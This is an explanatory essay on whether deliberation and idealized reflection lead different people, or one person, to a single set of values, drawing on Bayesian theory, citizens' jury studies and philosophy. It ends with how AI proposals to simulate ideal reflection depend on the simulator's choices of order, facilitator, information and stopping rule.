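Suppose one resident puts the odds that a new runway will bring more night flights at 100 to 1 in favour, and another puts them at 1 to 100. Both then receive a series of reports, each of which doubles the odds in favour. After ten reports, the first resident is at 102,400 to 1 and the second at about 10 to 1, which are probabilities of over 99.99 per cent and about 91 per cent. After twenty, both are above 99.9 per cent. The first resident's odds are still 10,000 times the second's, as they were at the start, but this hardly matters once both are nearly certain.

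Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers far more than this example. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, measure the distance between two people's beliefs as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one claim. According to the theorem, a person should be certain (in the sense of giving it probability 1) that this distance will shrink to zero, provided that

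- both people learn the same evidence and update by Bayes' rule
- the evidence keeps accumulating, and eventually settles every question they have beliefs about
- she gives zero probability to everything that the other person gives zero probability to.

The last condition is called absolute continuity. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if it holds in both directions, both people should expect to agree. Huttegger's *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (2015) extends the theorem to a form of Jeffrey's rule, which covers evidence that people are unsure of. Nielsen and Stewart point out that Huttegger also identifies cases of uncertain evidence in which disagreement lasts.

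Absolute continuity matters because no evidence can raise a probability of zero under Bayes' rule. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require this condition, and that it assumes a lot of initial agreement. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* considers two people who watch an endless sequence of zeros and ones. If their initial beliefs are drawn at random, under a very broad definition of "random", there is no chance that they will come to agree even on how likely the next number is to be a one. This result probably overstates the problem for people from the same town, whose beliefs have common sources, but it shows that agreement isn't automatic.

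The theorem also concerns unlimited evidence, and a limited amount can push reasonable people further apart. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts put a party's chance of winning an election at 42 and 58 per cent. Both then learn which candidates won the primaries, and their estimates move to 33 and 67 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, because the first expert thinks the party has chosen its weaker candidate and the second thinks it has chosen its stronger one.

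### Do questions of value meet the conditions?

Residents who disagree about the airport may disagree about facts, such as how many jobs expansion would create, or about values, such as how much quiet is worth giving up for a job. Enough evidence could settle the facts, but it is hard to think of an observation that would settle how much quiet is worth, so the evidence is not complete in the sense the theorem requires. Two residents could agree on every future noise reading and employment figure and still disagree about whether to expand.

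One reply is that some experiences are evidence about values. Someone who has lived beside a runway may know something about how much quiet matters that a noise map can't convey. But people would also have to agree on how to interpret such experiences, and even slight doubts about this can prevent agreement. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) models two people who see the same endless series of signals but are unsure what the signals mean. They come to agree about which signals to expect, but not necessarily about the underlying question.

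Suppose surveys near other airports keep finding that 60 per cent of residents no longer mind the noise. One person considers this three times as likely if noise does little harm as if it does serious harm. Another considers it three times as likely if noise does serious harm, because the worst-affected residents would have moved away. If both started at even odds, the first ends up 75 per cent confident that noise does little harm, and the second 25 per cent. Further surveys won't bring them closer, because both already expect the result to be 60 per cent.

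In this example, the two people interpret the surveys very differently. Acemoglu and colleagues show that substantial disagreement can last even if each person is almost certain how to interpret the evidence and expects to learn the truth. Whether it lasts depends on how much probability they give to unusual interpretations. Two people may also be close to agreement for a long time, then disagree more as they start to use finer details of the evidence.

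The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect that long study of shared evidence will reduce disagreements about facts, but weak reason to expect the same for values. It also assumes that people change their minds only by learning something new. In a real discussion, they may instead notice a consequence of what they already believed, or come to care about something they had ignored.

### When do opinions move?

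If more discussion gradually made the starting point matter less, the gaps between groups should shrink as discussion continues. Few studies have measured opinions during an event as well as before and after it. *Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) reports such measurements from a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Twelve randomly selected residents of the region spent a day on introductions and a site visit, two days questioning witnesses, and a day discussing the evidence and writing a report. They ranked five options for the road at the start, after questioning the witnesses, and at the end.

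In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) studied jurors who considered whether to close a road. At the start, closure was the first choice of two jurors and the last choice of seven. By the end, it was the first choice of seven. Goodin and Niemeyer found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They think that private reflection, or "deliberation within", may matter much more than theorists of deliberation usually assume. However, jurors also met during the information phase to discuss the issues and agree on questions for the witnesses, and they knew they would later have to defend their views.

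Chance may also have influenced the jurors. The bus was running late on the first day, so it turned round 10 km before the river and never reached the communities that use the road for access. The jurors got out instead on the steepest section, where workers had recently laid concrete through the forest. Niemeyer and Blamey think this led at least some of them to give more weight to the environment. Nobody can know how the jurors would have voted if they had met the people who depended on the road, but one more vote against closure would have produced a tie. Niemeyer and Blamey argue that, given such chance events, the jurors' considered reasons are a more defensible result than their final preferences.

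### Three juries that moved apart

The three Scottish juries on wind farms allow a rarer comparison because their members answered the same questions four times. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of 47 jurors. Each jury met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart. The table shows average support for wind power on a scale from −12 to 12.

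| Jury | Start | After witnesses | After the break | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aberfeldy (large wind farm nearby) | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.28 |
| Coldstream (none built or planned) | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh (small one proposed) | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |

Most of the change again came while jurors heard from witnesses. Across all three juries, average support fell by 3.11 points in that phase, by 0.02 over the break and by 0.81 during the final discussion. But the juries didn't converge. The gap between Aberfeldy and Helensburgh grew from 3.9 points to 9.8 on the first day, and ended at 10.5. Different witnesses can't easily explain this, since only the Coldstream jury had a change of witnesses.

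The jurors came from places with different experience of wind farms, so they may have had different reasons to welcome or oppose them. Something in the Helensburgh discussion may also have turned that jury against wind power, but the data can't separate these explanations because there was only one jury in each place. The data do show that two groups can follow the same programme and finish much further apart than they started.

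### Reading alone and talking together

Goodin and Niemeyer's result might suggest that people could reach the same conclusions by reading at home. An Irish study tested this more directly, using We the Citizens, a pilot citizens' assembly that brought 100 people together for a weekend in 2011. *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) compared them with 101 people who received the same written material on the economy but didn't attend, and with a control group that received nothing.

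Opposition to a property tax fell from 58 to 40 per cent among those who attended, and support for water charges rose from 62 to almost 85 per cent. The views of people who only received the material did not change significantly on either question. *Does talking matter?*, the published version of the study, concludes that deliberation has an effect separate from that of information.

This result calls for caution because the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, and those who attended were more interested in politics. The researchers also didn't check whether the others had read the material. When O'Malley and colleagues measured how far individuals had moved in either direction, instead of the change in the average, those who attended had moved significantly further on only two of eight questions. On both, the sale of state assets and student fees, the two expert speakers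 had agreed, so the experts may have persuaded the participants, rather than the participants persuading one another.

The Australian and Irish findings are compatible if information has most effect when people question it together and expect to discuss it. But just reading it may sometimes be enough to change opinions. O'Malley and colleagues cite a Danish deliberative poll on the euro in which opinions moved more in the three weeks between recruitment and the weekend event, when participants received the briefing, than during the event. That study had no control group, so news coverage could have caused some of the change.

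If opinions mostly change early, extra days of discussion may do little to undo the effect of an accident at the start. But people may also settle early because they have already found the conclusion the arguments support. Tracking one group can't distinguish these possibilities, because its opinions would stop changing in either case.

### Change over a longer process

There is less evidence on how opinions move over the months of an assembly. Thompson and colleagues report that in the Canadian assemblies, too, the information phase influenced members' attitudes most. However, British Columbia's assembly moved from one proportional system to another late in the process, which shows that important choices can still change near the end. Members may decide early what they want from a voting system and only later which system provides it.

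Research on how participants connect reasons to conclusions fits this interpretation. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) analysed 19 forums, including the Bloomfield Track jury. Participants typically rated 20 to 40 statements about an issue and gave their preferences among the policy options. The researchers checked, for each pair of participants, whether their level of agreement on the statements matched their level of agreement on the options. Two people who disagree on both therefore count as consistent, while two who agree on every statement but want opposite policies do not.

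Consistency increased in the vast majority of forums, and it increased most where organisers had first spent time building the group and its norms for discussion. Niemeyer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants came to agree on which considerations matter and what follows from them, even if they still disagreed about what to do. But this measures coherence within a group, so two groups could both become more consistent while developing different ideas of what the issue is about, much as the Texas polls became more orderly along different dimensions.

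### What remains after people go home

Ten months after the America in One Room weekend, participants' policy views had moved most of the way back to where they started. Their starting opinions therefore predicted their long-run views better than one would expect from the changes over the weekend. Any influence of a particular facilitator or small group on policy views probably faded too, though the researchers didn't test this.

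Other effects seem to have lasted. Fishkin and colleagues found that former participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group did. Participants were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This difference wasn't there at the end of the weekend, so they seem to have continued learning after they left.

Their voting intentions differed even more. In October 2020, the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, while former participants favoured him by 28.2 points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", but the mechanisms they measured explain little of the gap. They estimate that the change in policy views over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, whereas the 24-point difference in his lead amounts to about 12 points of vote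 share. The two groups had similar demographics and party loyalties, so a pre-existing difference between them is less likely but still possible.

If the effect is real, a weekend of deliberation can have lasting consequences even after people return to their old policy views, because it changes what they pay attention to afterwards. Two groups that leave separate events with the same opinions could later diverge if one event made people more interested in politics than the other did.

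### Days and months, but not years

All of this evidence covers short periods. None of the juries or weekend events lasted more than four days, and citizens' assemblies usually last months. *The Evolution of Citizens’ Attitudes towards questions of Reform*, by Suiter, Farrell and Harris, studied Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which ran for 14 months, but this was a single body with nothing to compare it with. No experiment has repeated a deliberation lasting years.

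Results from short studies can't simply be extrapolated to longer periods. Suppose two groups start one point apart on a ten-point scale, and the gap is 0.6 points after one day and 0.4 after two. If it continues to shrink by a third each day, it will be about 0.02 points after ten days. But the same three figures also fit a gap that moves halfway towards 0.2 points each day. In that case, the gap will still be about 0.2 points after ten days and will never fall below that.

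## Do philosophical accounts of ideal reflection yield one endpoint?

Nobody can run a deliberation for an unlimited time, so experiments can't show where it would end. Philosophers who define a person's real values by the outcome of idealized reflection therefore have to describe ideal conditions for thinking. Whether only one outcome is possible depends partly on which conditions they choose.

### What a fully informed person would want

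People often want things that would be bad for them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. Many philosophers still think that what is good for her must depend on her own wants, not somebody else's standard. Full-information theories try to respect both points by defining what is good for a person as what she would want if she were fully informed.

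In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), an influential account of this kind, Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton, in two papers of 1986, imagined a counterpart of the person who knows everything about her and her situation and reasons without error. On this account, what is good for her is what the counterpart would want her to want, which can differ from what he wants for himself. For example, someone who knows every street in a city has no use for a map, but he would want a lost tourist to have one.

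Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that a person can represent the same fact in many ways, which may lead to different desires. "Nine patients in ten survive" and "one patient in ten dies" state the same fact, but the experiments on wording described earlier suggest that people may react to them differently. Vividness doesn't settle which representation to use, since a picture of a recovered patient and a picture of a grieving family can be equally vivid. If the person considers both, she has to do so in some order and some number of times. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, adds that repetition can leave people bored, bitter or indifferent.

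The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, replies that Loeb treats an ideal judge too much like a human being, and that a sufficiently powerful mind need not have our weaknesses. But this reply faces another of Velleman's objections. Real people can't know everything, so a person who did would need a different mind, and "there may be many different alterations that would do the trick". Removing the capacity for boredom is one. Different alterations could produce different desires, and the phrase "if she were fully informed" leaves open which to make.

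### Two lives in two orders

A person may have to live a life to learn what it is like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, therefore considers a judge who tries out the possible lives. In the serial version, she lives them one after another and remembers the earlier ones. In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before starting the next and gets all her memories back at the end. Sobel concludes that the full-information approach is "unworkable".

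Suppose Maria is deciding whether to become a surgeon or a shepherd. As a surgeon she would come to care most about skill and being needed, and as a shepherd about quiet and time to think. The table shows how she would rate both lives out of ten, first by the standards she would hold as a surgeon and then by those she would hold as a shepherd.

| Standards | Surgeon's life | Shepherd's life |
|---|---|---|
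| Acquired as a surgeon | 8 | 5 |
| Acquired as a shepherd | 4 | 7 |

In the serial version, suppose the standards of the most recent life get 60 per cent of the weight in her final judgment. If she lives as a shepherd and then as a surgeon, she scores the surgeon's life 6.4 and the shepherd's 5.8. In the reverse order, she scores the surgeon's life 5.6 and the shepherd's 6.2. She prefers whichever life she tried last, although she has had both lives in either case. If her first life shaped her more, she would prefer whichever she tried first.

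The serial version also changes the lives Maria is trying to learn about, since a shepherd who remembers forty years as a surgeon doesn't have an ordinary shepherd's life. Amnesia solves this problem by letting her experience each life without remembering any other. But once her memories return, she still has to weigh the two sets of standards against each other. If she weighs them equally, both lives score 6, and even a slight difference in weight puts one life ahead.

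Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) helps explain why the weights are hard to find. Norlin (1995), reviewing it, contrasts choosing an ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating licorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but living either of these lives means developing or suppressing certain sensibilities. Rosati argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that people have reason to care what such an adviser wants for them, since the adviser may care about things that don't matter to them.

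The order can affect the choice only between lives that the two sets of standards rank differently, though these are probably the lives people most want advice about. If a surgical career ruined by chronic pain scored only 2 on both sets, for example, Maria would rank it last whatever the weights.

### Can the defenders fix the weights?

Gwern identifies a premise in Sobel's argument that the judge must never make a mistake, and rejects it because no judge could meet that standard. But on a full-information theory, the informed person's wants are supposed to make a life good for her. Gwern's reply would be a good one if Maria's two verdicts were instead slightly inaccurate measurements of something independent of them. A reader's comment on Gwern's essay quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who argues that charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch.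 If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right, and charging the battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, a full-information theorist can't prefer one order of sampling for its accuracy unless there is something independent for the result to match.

Gwern describes one defence in which the judge compares lives two at a time and gives points for each comparison. This works best if she judges only how satisfying each life felt. She can relive the two lives with amnesia as often as necessary, and other judges who had the same experiences should mostly agree with her. But Maria may not want the most satisfying life. If it involved betraying her friends, she might want another one even after living both. So there could be a single answer to how satisfying a life feels but several answers to what she would want.

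Gwern also cites a defence by Anton Tupa, who doubts that the judge has to live the lives, because knowing facts about them may be enough. Maria would then avoid acquiring two sets of standards, but she would need descriptions of the lives, which would bring back Velleman's problem of how to represent the facts.

A more promising reply uses ideals that Maria already has. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu argues against Rosati that a person's motivations include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If Maria already wants to become someone others can rely on, she has a reason to give more weight to the surgeon's standards. Her present ideals don't depend on the order in which she samples the lives, so they could remove the order effect. But they may be too vague to settle the matter, or they may change as she learns more.

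Norlin suggests a more modest theory that defines full information as everything the person is capable of knowing. This removes the need for a superhuman adviser, but Maria would still learn those facts in some order.

### Reflective equilibrium

Full-information theories start from what a person wants, while other accounts start from her moral convictions. She looks for principles that fit those convictions, and when a principle conflicts with a conviction, she revises one or the other until her principles and convictions fit together. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), adapting an idea that Nelson Goodman had used for logic.

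*Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022) gives the example of Oona, who believes that hard work deserves reward, that taxes should provide a good life for everyone, and that others should generally leave people's economic choices alone. She compares a roughly utilitarian principle, which maximises total well-being, with a roughly Rawlsian one, which requires fair opportunities and economic rules that benefit the worst-off most. She also believes that nobody is morally responsible for anything, because earlier causes determine everything people do.

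If Oona keeps that last belief, she can give up the idea that hard work deserves a reward, stop insisting on economic freedom, and accept the utilitarian principle. This would make her beliefs coherent. But she trusts her moral convictions more than her metaphysics, so she adopts the Rawlsian principle and makes smaller changes elsewhere. The same initial beliefs could therefore lead to either of two coherent results, depending on how confident she is in each belief. Kauppinen and Hirvelä note that a person's confidence can change during reflection. If Oona had begun by reading a persuasive book on determinism, she might have become a utilitarian.

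In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked whether an ideal reflective equilibrium exists and, if so, whether there is only one, but he did not try to answer. In *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1974), he distinguished a narrow equilibrium, in which a person mainly tidies up her existing views, from a wide one, in which she has considered all plausible moral conceptions and the arguments for them. He warned that people might hold contrary moral conceptions even if everyone reached a wide equilibrium. He proposed to set aside the question of moral truth and study the conceptions people would hold.

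The result can also depend on which version of the method a person uses, and Kauppinen and Hirvelä describe a scheme that generates 256 versions. Versions can differ in whether they admit weakly held convictions. In a case adapted from Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, someone weakly favours the verdict of principle P in nine cases and is certain of the verdict of principle Q in a tenth. If she may use only confident convictions, only the tenth case counts, and it supports Q. If she may use all her convictions, P matches nine of the ten cases, though her certainty about the tenth might outweigh the rest. Knight thinks she should use all her convictions and weigh them.

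Another choice is whether anything other than argument may change her mind. Knight follows Michael DePaul in distinguishing a conservative reading of the method from a radical one. On the conservative reading, her initial convictions and her confidence in them determine every revision, so "perhaps a machine" could do the rest. On the radical reading, she may also revise her views after other experiences, such as watching a film about people whose lives are unlike her own. Knight prefers the radical reading because someone who can only tidy up her initial views can't discover that they were badly mistaken. He recommends experiences that offset the biases of her upbringing. This advice is sensible, but it makes her conclusions depend more on the route she takes to them, because a film can change how she judges the next argument.

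Critics complain that the method doesn't determine which theory to accept. Knight answers that they wrongly assume a theory can be chosen without relying on anyone's judgment. He may be right that people have no better method. That would justify using it, but would not show that it leads to a single endpoint.

### A formal model

To make the method precise enough for a computer to run, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a model with two main parts. One is a set of commitments, which are the sentences on a topic that a person accepts. The other is a theory, which is a consistent set of principles meant to account for them. The links between sentences, such as which ones imply which others, are fixed in advance. The person tries to maximise the score

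Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness,

where the three weights α add up to 1. Account measures how closely the theory's implications match her current commitments. Systematicity is higher when few principles have many implications. Faithfulness is higher when she has kept more of her initial commitments.

She first holds her commitments fixed and chooses the theory with the highest score. Then she holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments with the highest score. She repeats these two steps until nothing changes. She always stops eventually, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations.

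The main example has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. Beisbart and colleagues tried four starting points, with weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness.

| Start | Initial commitments | Principle at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| C | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 or 2 |
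| D | 3, 4, 5, not 6, 7 | 1 |

Starting points A, B and D all lead to the same theory and the same commitments, even though B includes sentence 2, which contradicts the final theory. This fits the view that reflection has a single endpoint. But in C, each possible principle agrees with three commitments, contradicts one and leaves one unexplained, so all the possible principles score equally. In one run, the person begins with sentences 2 and 3 as her principles, then drops 3 to simplify the theory, and finally gives up 3 as a commitment too. She could equally well have begun with 1 and 7. The model breaks such ties at random, so two people with the same commitments and the same rules can finish with opposite principles.

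Beisbart and colleagues also ran the model from 500 random starting points. In 95 per cent of these runs, the person reached the highest score possible for her starting point. When they instead varied the weights across the four examples, she did so in 88 per cent of 500 runs. These figures measure whether she finds a best result for herself, not whether different people find the same one. The best result can vary with the starting point because faithfulness is part of the score. It can also vary with the weights, and they leave open whether the method requires particular weights or lets each person set her own.

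The model also leaves out the most familiar source of order effects, hearing one argument before another, because the person in it sees every sentence and every implication from the start. If a single endpoint is not guaranteed even then, we have less reason to expect one from people who meet arguments one at a time.

### Do different people converge?

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used computer simulations to test whether people with differing views come together. The model increased agreement but did not yield a unique result. Two people could, for instance, go from agreeing on four questions out of ten to agreeing on seven and still hold different views. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is best understood as a pluralist account of justification, in which more than one position can be justified.

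Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, are less optimistic. In their model, people consider one case at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. When a person's principle conflicts with her intuition about a case, she can ignore the intuition, put the case off, change the principle, or relax how closely cases must fit it. Two people could start with the same principle and intuitions and see the same cases, yet one might change her principle where the other ignores his intuition. Both would be applying the method correctly, and their choices could affect how they handle every later case.

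Everyone in the simulations reached an equilibrium, but groups rarely converged on a small number of them. People could diverge even if they shared intuitions, initial principles and strategies for handling conflicts. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made assumptions that favour success, so they argue that agreement should be harder for real people who reflect alone. The simulated people never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that interaction produces much of the agreement found in real communities. If so, separate communities might still settle on different views, like separate groups in the naming game described earlier.

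### Would fully rational people agree?

Some philosophers have argued that perfect rationality would guarantee agreement. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that calling something desirable implies that all fully rational people would want it. He meant all possible people, because actual people could agree by accident, for example if everyone alive happened to want nothing but pleasure. Smith expected moral disagreement to shrink as people became better at critical thinking and relied less on religion, because they would give up convictions that no good argument supported.

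Thirty years later, Smith (2024) judged in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* that this argument had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully consider each other's premises and find grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who bases morality on principles that people could justify to one another. If one of them is not fully rational, his premises must be at fault. But Smith could not identify the faulty premises without assuming what fully rational people would agree on, which was what he had set out to prove.

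Smith now defends a more limited convergence, based on what it takes to be a good agent. An ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do, but her own later desires may conflict with her present plans, and other people may get in her way. Smith argues that ideal agents would be most reliable if they all wanted everyone to have the abilities needed to pursue their goals and wanted not to interfere with one another. He therefore counts these desires as part of being an ideal agent. Their other desires can differ, and Smith no longer finds this worrying, since it leaves people free to choose how to live.

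Even if this argument works, it leaves much open. Smith accepts that the two shared desires are extremely vague in content and weight, and that people may need social rules to make them precise. Two ideal agents could both want to help and not to interfere, yet disagree about whether to tax a rich man to pay for a clinic. Smith also derives the convergence from his conception of an ideal agent, not from a prediction about where reflection leads. A person who cares nothing for strangers might reflect forever without coming to care, and Smith would then count her as less than ideal. His position is coherent, but it doesn't show that she would reach the same endpoint as everyone else.

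Moral realists, who think that moral truths exist whatever anyone believes, have another reason to expect agreement. If careful reflection is sensitive to these truths, people who reflect carefully should converge on them, much as astronomers' estimates converge on a planet's actual position. Derek Parfit predicted in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts and reflected carefully without distorting influences.

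Whether reflection leads people to the same answer depends on how reliably they judge the relevant considerations. Suppose a moral question turns on 101 separate considerations, and people choose the side that most of them seem to favour. If each person has an independent 60 per cent chance of judging each consideration correctly, about 98 per cent of people will reach the right answer. If everyone has only a 40 per cent chance, nearly all will agree on the wrong answer. If some people have a 60 per cent chance and others 40, the two groups will mostly end up on opposite sides, even after careful reflection. The order effects found among professional philosophers give reason to doubt that moral judgment is sensitive only to what matters, although they don't show how reliable it is overall.

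Agreement on facts should help people converge to some extent. *The playing field of empirical facts* (Cordes, 2024) argues that people need factual beliefs to apply a principle to a case, so a factual discovery can upset an equilibrium and lead someone to change her principles. If Oona learned that extra money improves the well-being of the poor no more than that of the rich, the utilitarian principle would no longer support redistribution in the way she expected. But Shinger and Shcanlon could agree on every fact of this kind and still disagree about morality.

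Realism doesn't require convergence either. Smith acknowledges Sarah McGrath's argument that moral truths could exist even if ideal reasoners would not all agree about them. He thinks realists can't accept this possibility if they hold, as he does, that moral facts give every rational agent a reason to act. On other realist views, two people could reach different endpoints even though only one was right.

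### One endpoint, several, or no fact

Ideal reflection could fail to have a single endpoint in two ways. There may be several equally good endpoints, as in start C of the formal model, where a person can reach either of two principles without making a mistake and both score the same. Or there may be no fact about where she would end up, which would be so if "ideal conditions" left too much of the process unspecified, as Velleman argues, or if her views never settled. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, an online comment from 2013, suggests that a person's conclusions might keep wandering as she returned to arguments she had already considered.

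If reflection has several endpoints, what they share can still count as what the person really values. Maria would rank both healthy lives above the one ruined by pain, whichever order she sampled them in. A reader of Gwern's essay suggests treating two lives as incomparable when some informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other. The theory would then rank some of Maria's options and leave the rest for her to decide, much as "bald" clearly applies to some heads but has unclear cases.

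None of the arguments for convergence establishes a single endpoint for every question. Smith's revised argument covers only two vague desires, and the realist argument depends on a sensitivity to moral truth that nobody has demonstrated. The models show that several endpoints are possible under rules many philosophers would accept, but they are too simple to show how often real people have more than one. It seems most plausible that a person's possible endpoints share some conclusions and differ on others, though how much they share is unknown.

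If there is no fact about where reflection would end, nothing guarantees even this common ground. A theorist would first have to specify the process, for example by requiring amnesia between lives and equal weight for the standards learned in each. There might then be a definite answer to what Maria would want, but a different specification could give a different answer. The theorist can't defend the specification by appealing to what Maria would want on ideal reflection, because that has no definite meaning until the process is specified.

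## Would whoever simulates ideal reflection be choosing its answer?

Some AI researchers have proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want after ideal reflection, then act on the result. The AI would need a definite answer, and somebody would have to specify the process that produces it. If reflection has more than one possible endpoint, whoever specifies the process may also be choosing the answer, even if they don't mean to.

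### Two proposals that need an endpoint

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known the facts. The proposal extends this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

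Yudkowsky calls the procedure that leads from a real person to an extrapolated wish a "dynamic", and names two ways its result can be poorly defined. "Spread" is high when the wish is unpredictable or random, for example if a person has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, for example if a person wouldn't want a banana once she had one, but would complain if she didn't get one.

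Path dependence creates spread, and Yudkowsky expects some of it. His example is Fred, who comes from a hunter-gatherer society that has never heard of AI and would need years of education before he could design one. Different possible versions of Fred would probably design different AIs. When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop and ask a programmer, or shut down safely, instead of guessing. He therefore doesn't assume that reflection always has a single endpoint. But the amount of spread the AI finds will depend on which versions of Fred it simulates. If it gave every version the same teachers and the same books in the same order, it might find very little.

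Another proposal is a form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The online reference entry *Indirect normativity* explains that such approaches specify an AI's values by pointing to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) tried to define such a goal precisely. In his version, a person reflects in an idealised environment and eventually produces a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

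Defining ideal reflection precisely doesn't remove path dependence, and can make it harder to notice. A fully precise definition picks out one process and therefore one utility function, even if a trivial change to the definition would have picked out another.

### Avoidable pitfalls and unavoidable judgment calls

Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, describes what such a reflection process might be like for the person in it. In his favourite version, she lives somewhere comfortable with a superintelligent adviser and can run virtual experiments on copies of herself. She could find out, for example, what she would value if she had read certain philosophers before a certain website rather than after.

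Many things could go wrong. She might try a simulation of pleasure and lose centuries to it. She might break down, or her copies might refuse to cooperate. Attackers might run simulations of her reflection to learn how to influence it. Gloor thinks she could avoid these pitfalls in theory, although it might be difficult in practice.

Other problems have no correct solution. If she reflects alone for years, loneliness may affect her conclusions, but if she has company, her choice of companions will affect them. Without competition for status, she may think more carefully, or she may adopt values that could never motivate her in ordinary life. Some people dedicate themselves to a cause because they see urgent suffering around them, and she may never feel that urgency while the outside world is paused. The order in which she meets new ideas and the adviser's wording can also affect her conclusions.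 She can't avoid these choices, because leaving them to someone else or to chance also settles them.

Gloor calls a person's values "under-defined" if small changes in the set-up would lead her to adopt very different values with confidence, meaning that no fact about her determines which set is hers. He quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who concludes that a person can't forever try to approximate the self she would become, and "must actively create" herself. On this view, reflection can inform her, but at some point she has to commit to certain principles or ways of reasoning, and no amount of information will do that for her. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that underdetermination is a problem even for subjectivists, who think that what a person has reason to do depends on her own attitudes. Horne also offers a solution based on how some reflective people already deliberate.

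Gloor's distinction is useful, but the line between pitfalls and judgment calls isn't sharp. He treats unfairly persuasive arguments as a pitfall, and imagines a sweet so delicious that people who taste it give up all their other values to get more. This looks like a trap to an outsider, but someone who has tasted the sweet may reply that the outsider doesn't know what he is missing. To keep such sweets out of the simulation, its designer has to make a judgment call about which influences are legitimate.

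### What the simulator has to decide

Whoever designs and runs the simulation has to make at least six choices. Each resembles something that has affected real people's conclusions or the outcome of a vote.

| Choice | What the simulator must fix | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arguments | What the simulated person hears first, and how soon the other side follows | Reversing the order of two moral cases shifted academics' average rating of one case by a full point on a seven-point scale |
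| Facilitator | What the adviser raises, and how it words things | Three short statements by a moderator moved students' votes by about 20 points |
| Starting group | Who else takes part, and what they think at the start | Americans seated at random with more conservative people became more conservative |
| Information | Which facts, witnesses and experiences to include | Finns who had heard only from health experts became more favourable to binding Covid rules, until they heard from other experts |
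| Stopping rule | How long reflection lasts, or what counts as finished | British Columbia's assembly changed its preferred voting system late in the process |
| Combining results | Whether to vote, average or bargain, and in what order | When majorities go in a circle, the order of votes alone can determine the winner |

A simulation might remove order effects caused by forgetting, since a simulated person need not forget on Sunday what she heard on Saturday. But perfect memory wouldn't help if she looked harder for flaws in whichever argument came second. The simulator could make her examine both equally, but would then have to decide how long she should search and when an objection is good enough to count.

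The choices also multiply. If each of the six had only three reasonable options, there would be 3⁶, or 729, different procedures.

### A majority that depends on the mix of runs

One obvious response is to run the simulation many times and see where most runs end. Suppose a machine simulates a resident of the airport town. Every run in which she hears about jobs first ends with her supporting expansion. When she hears about noise first, only a third of runs end that way. If x is the share of runs that start with jobs, the share that end in support is

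x + (1 − x)/3 = (1 + 2x)/3.

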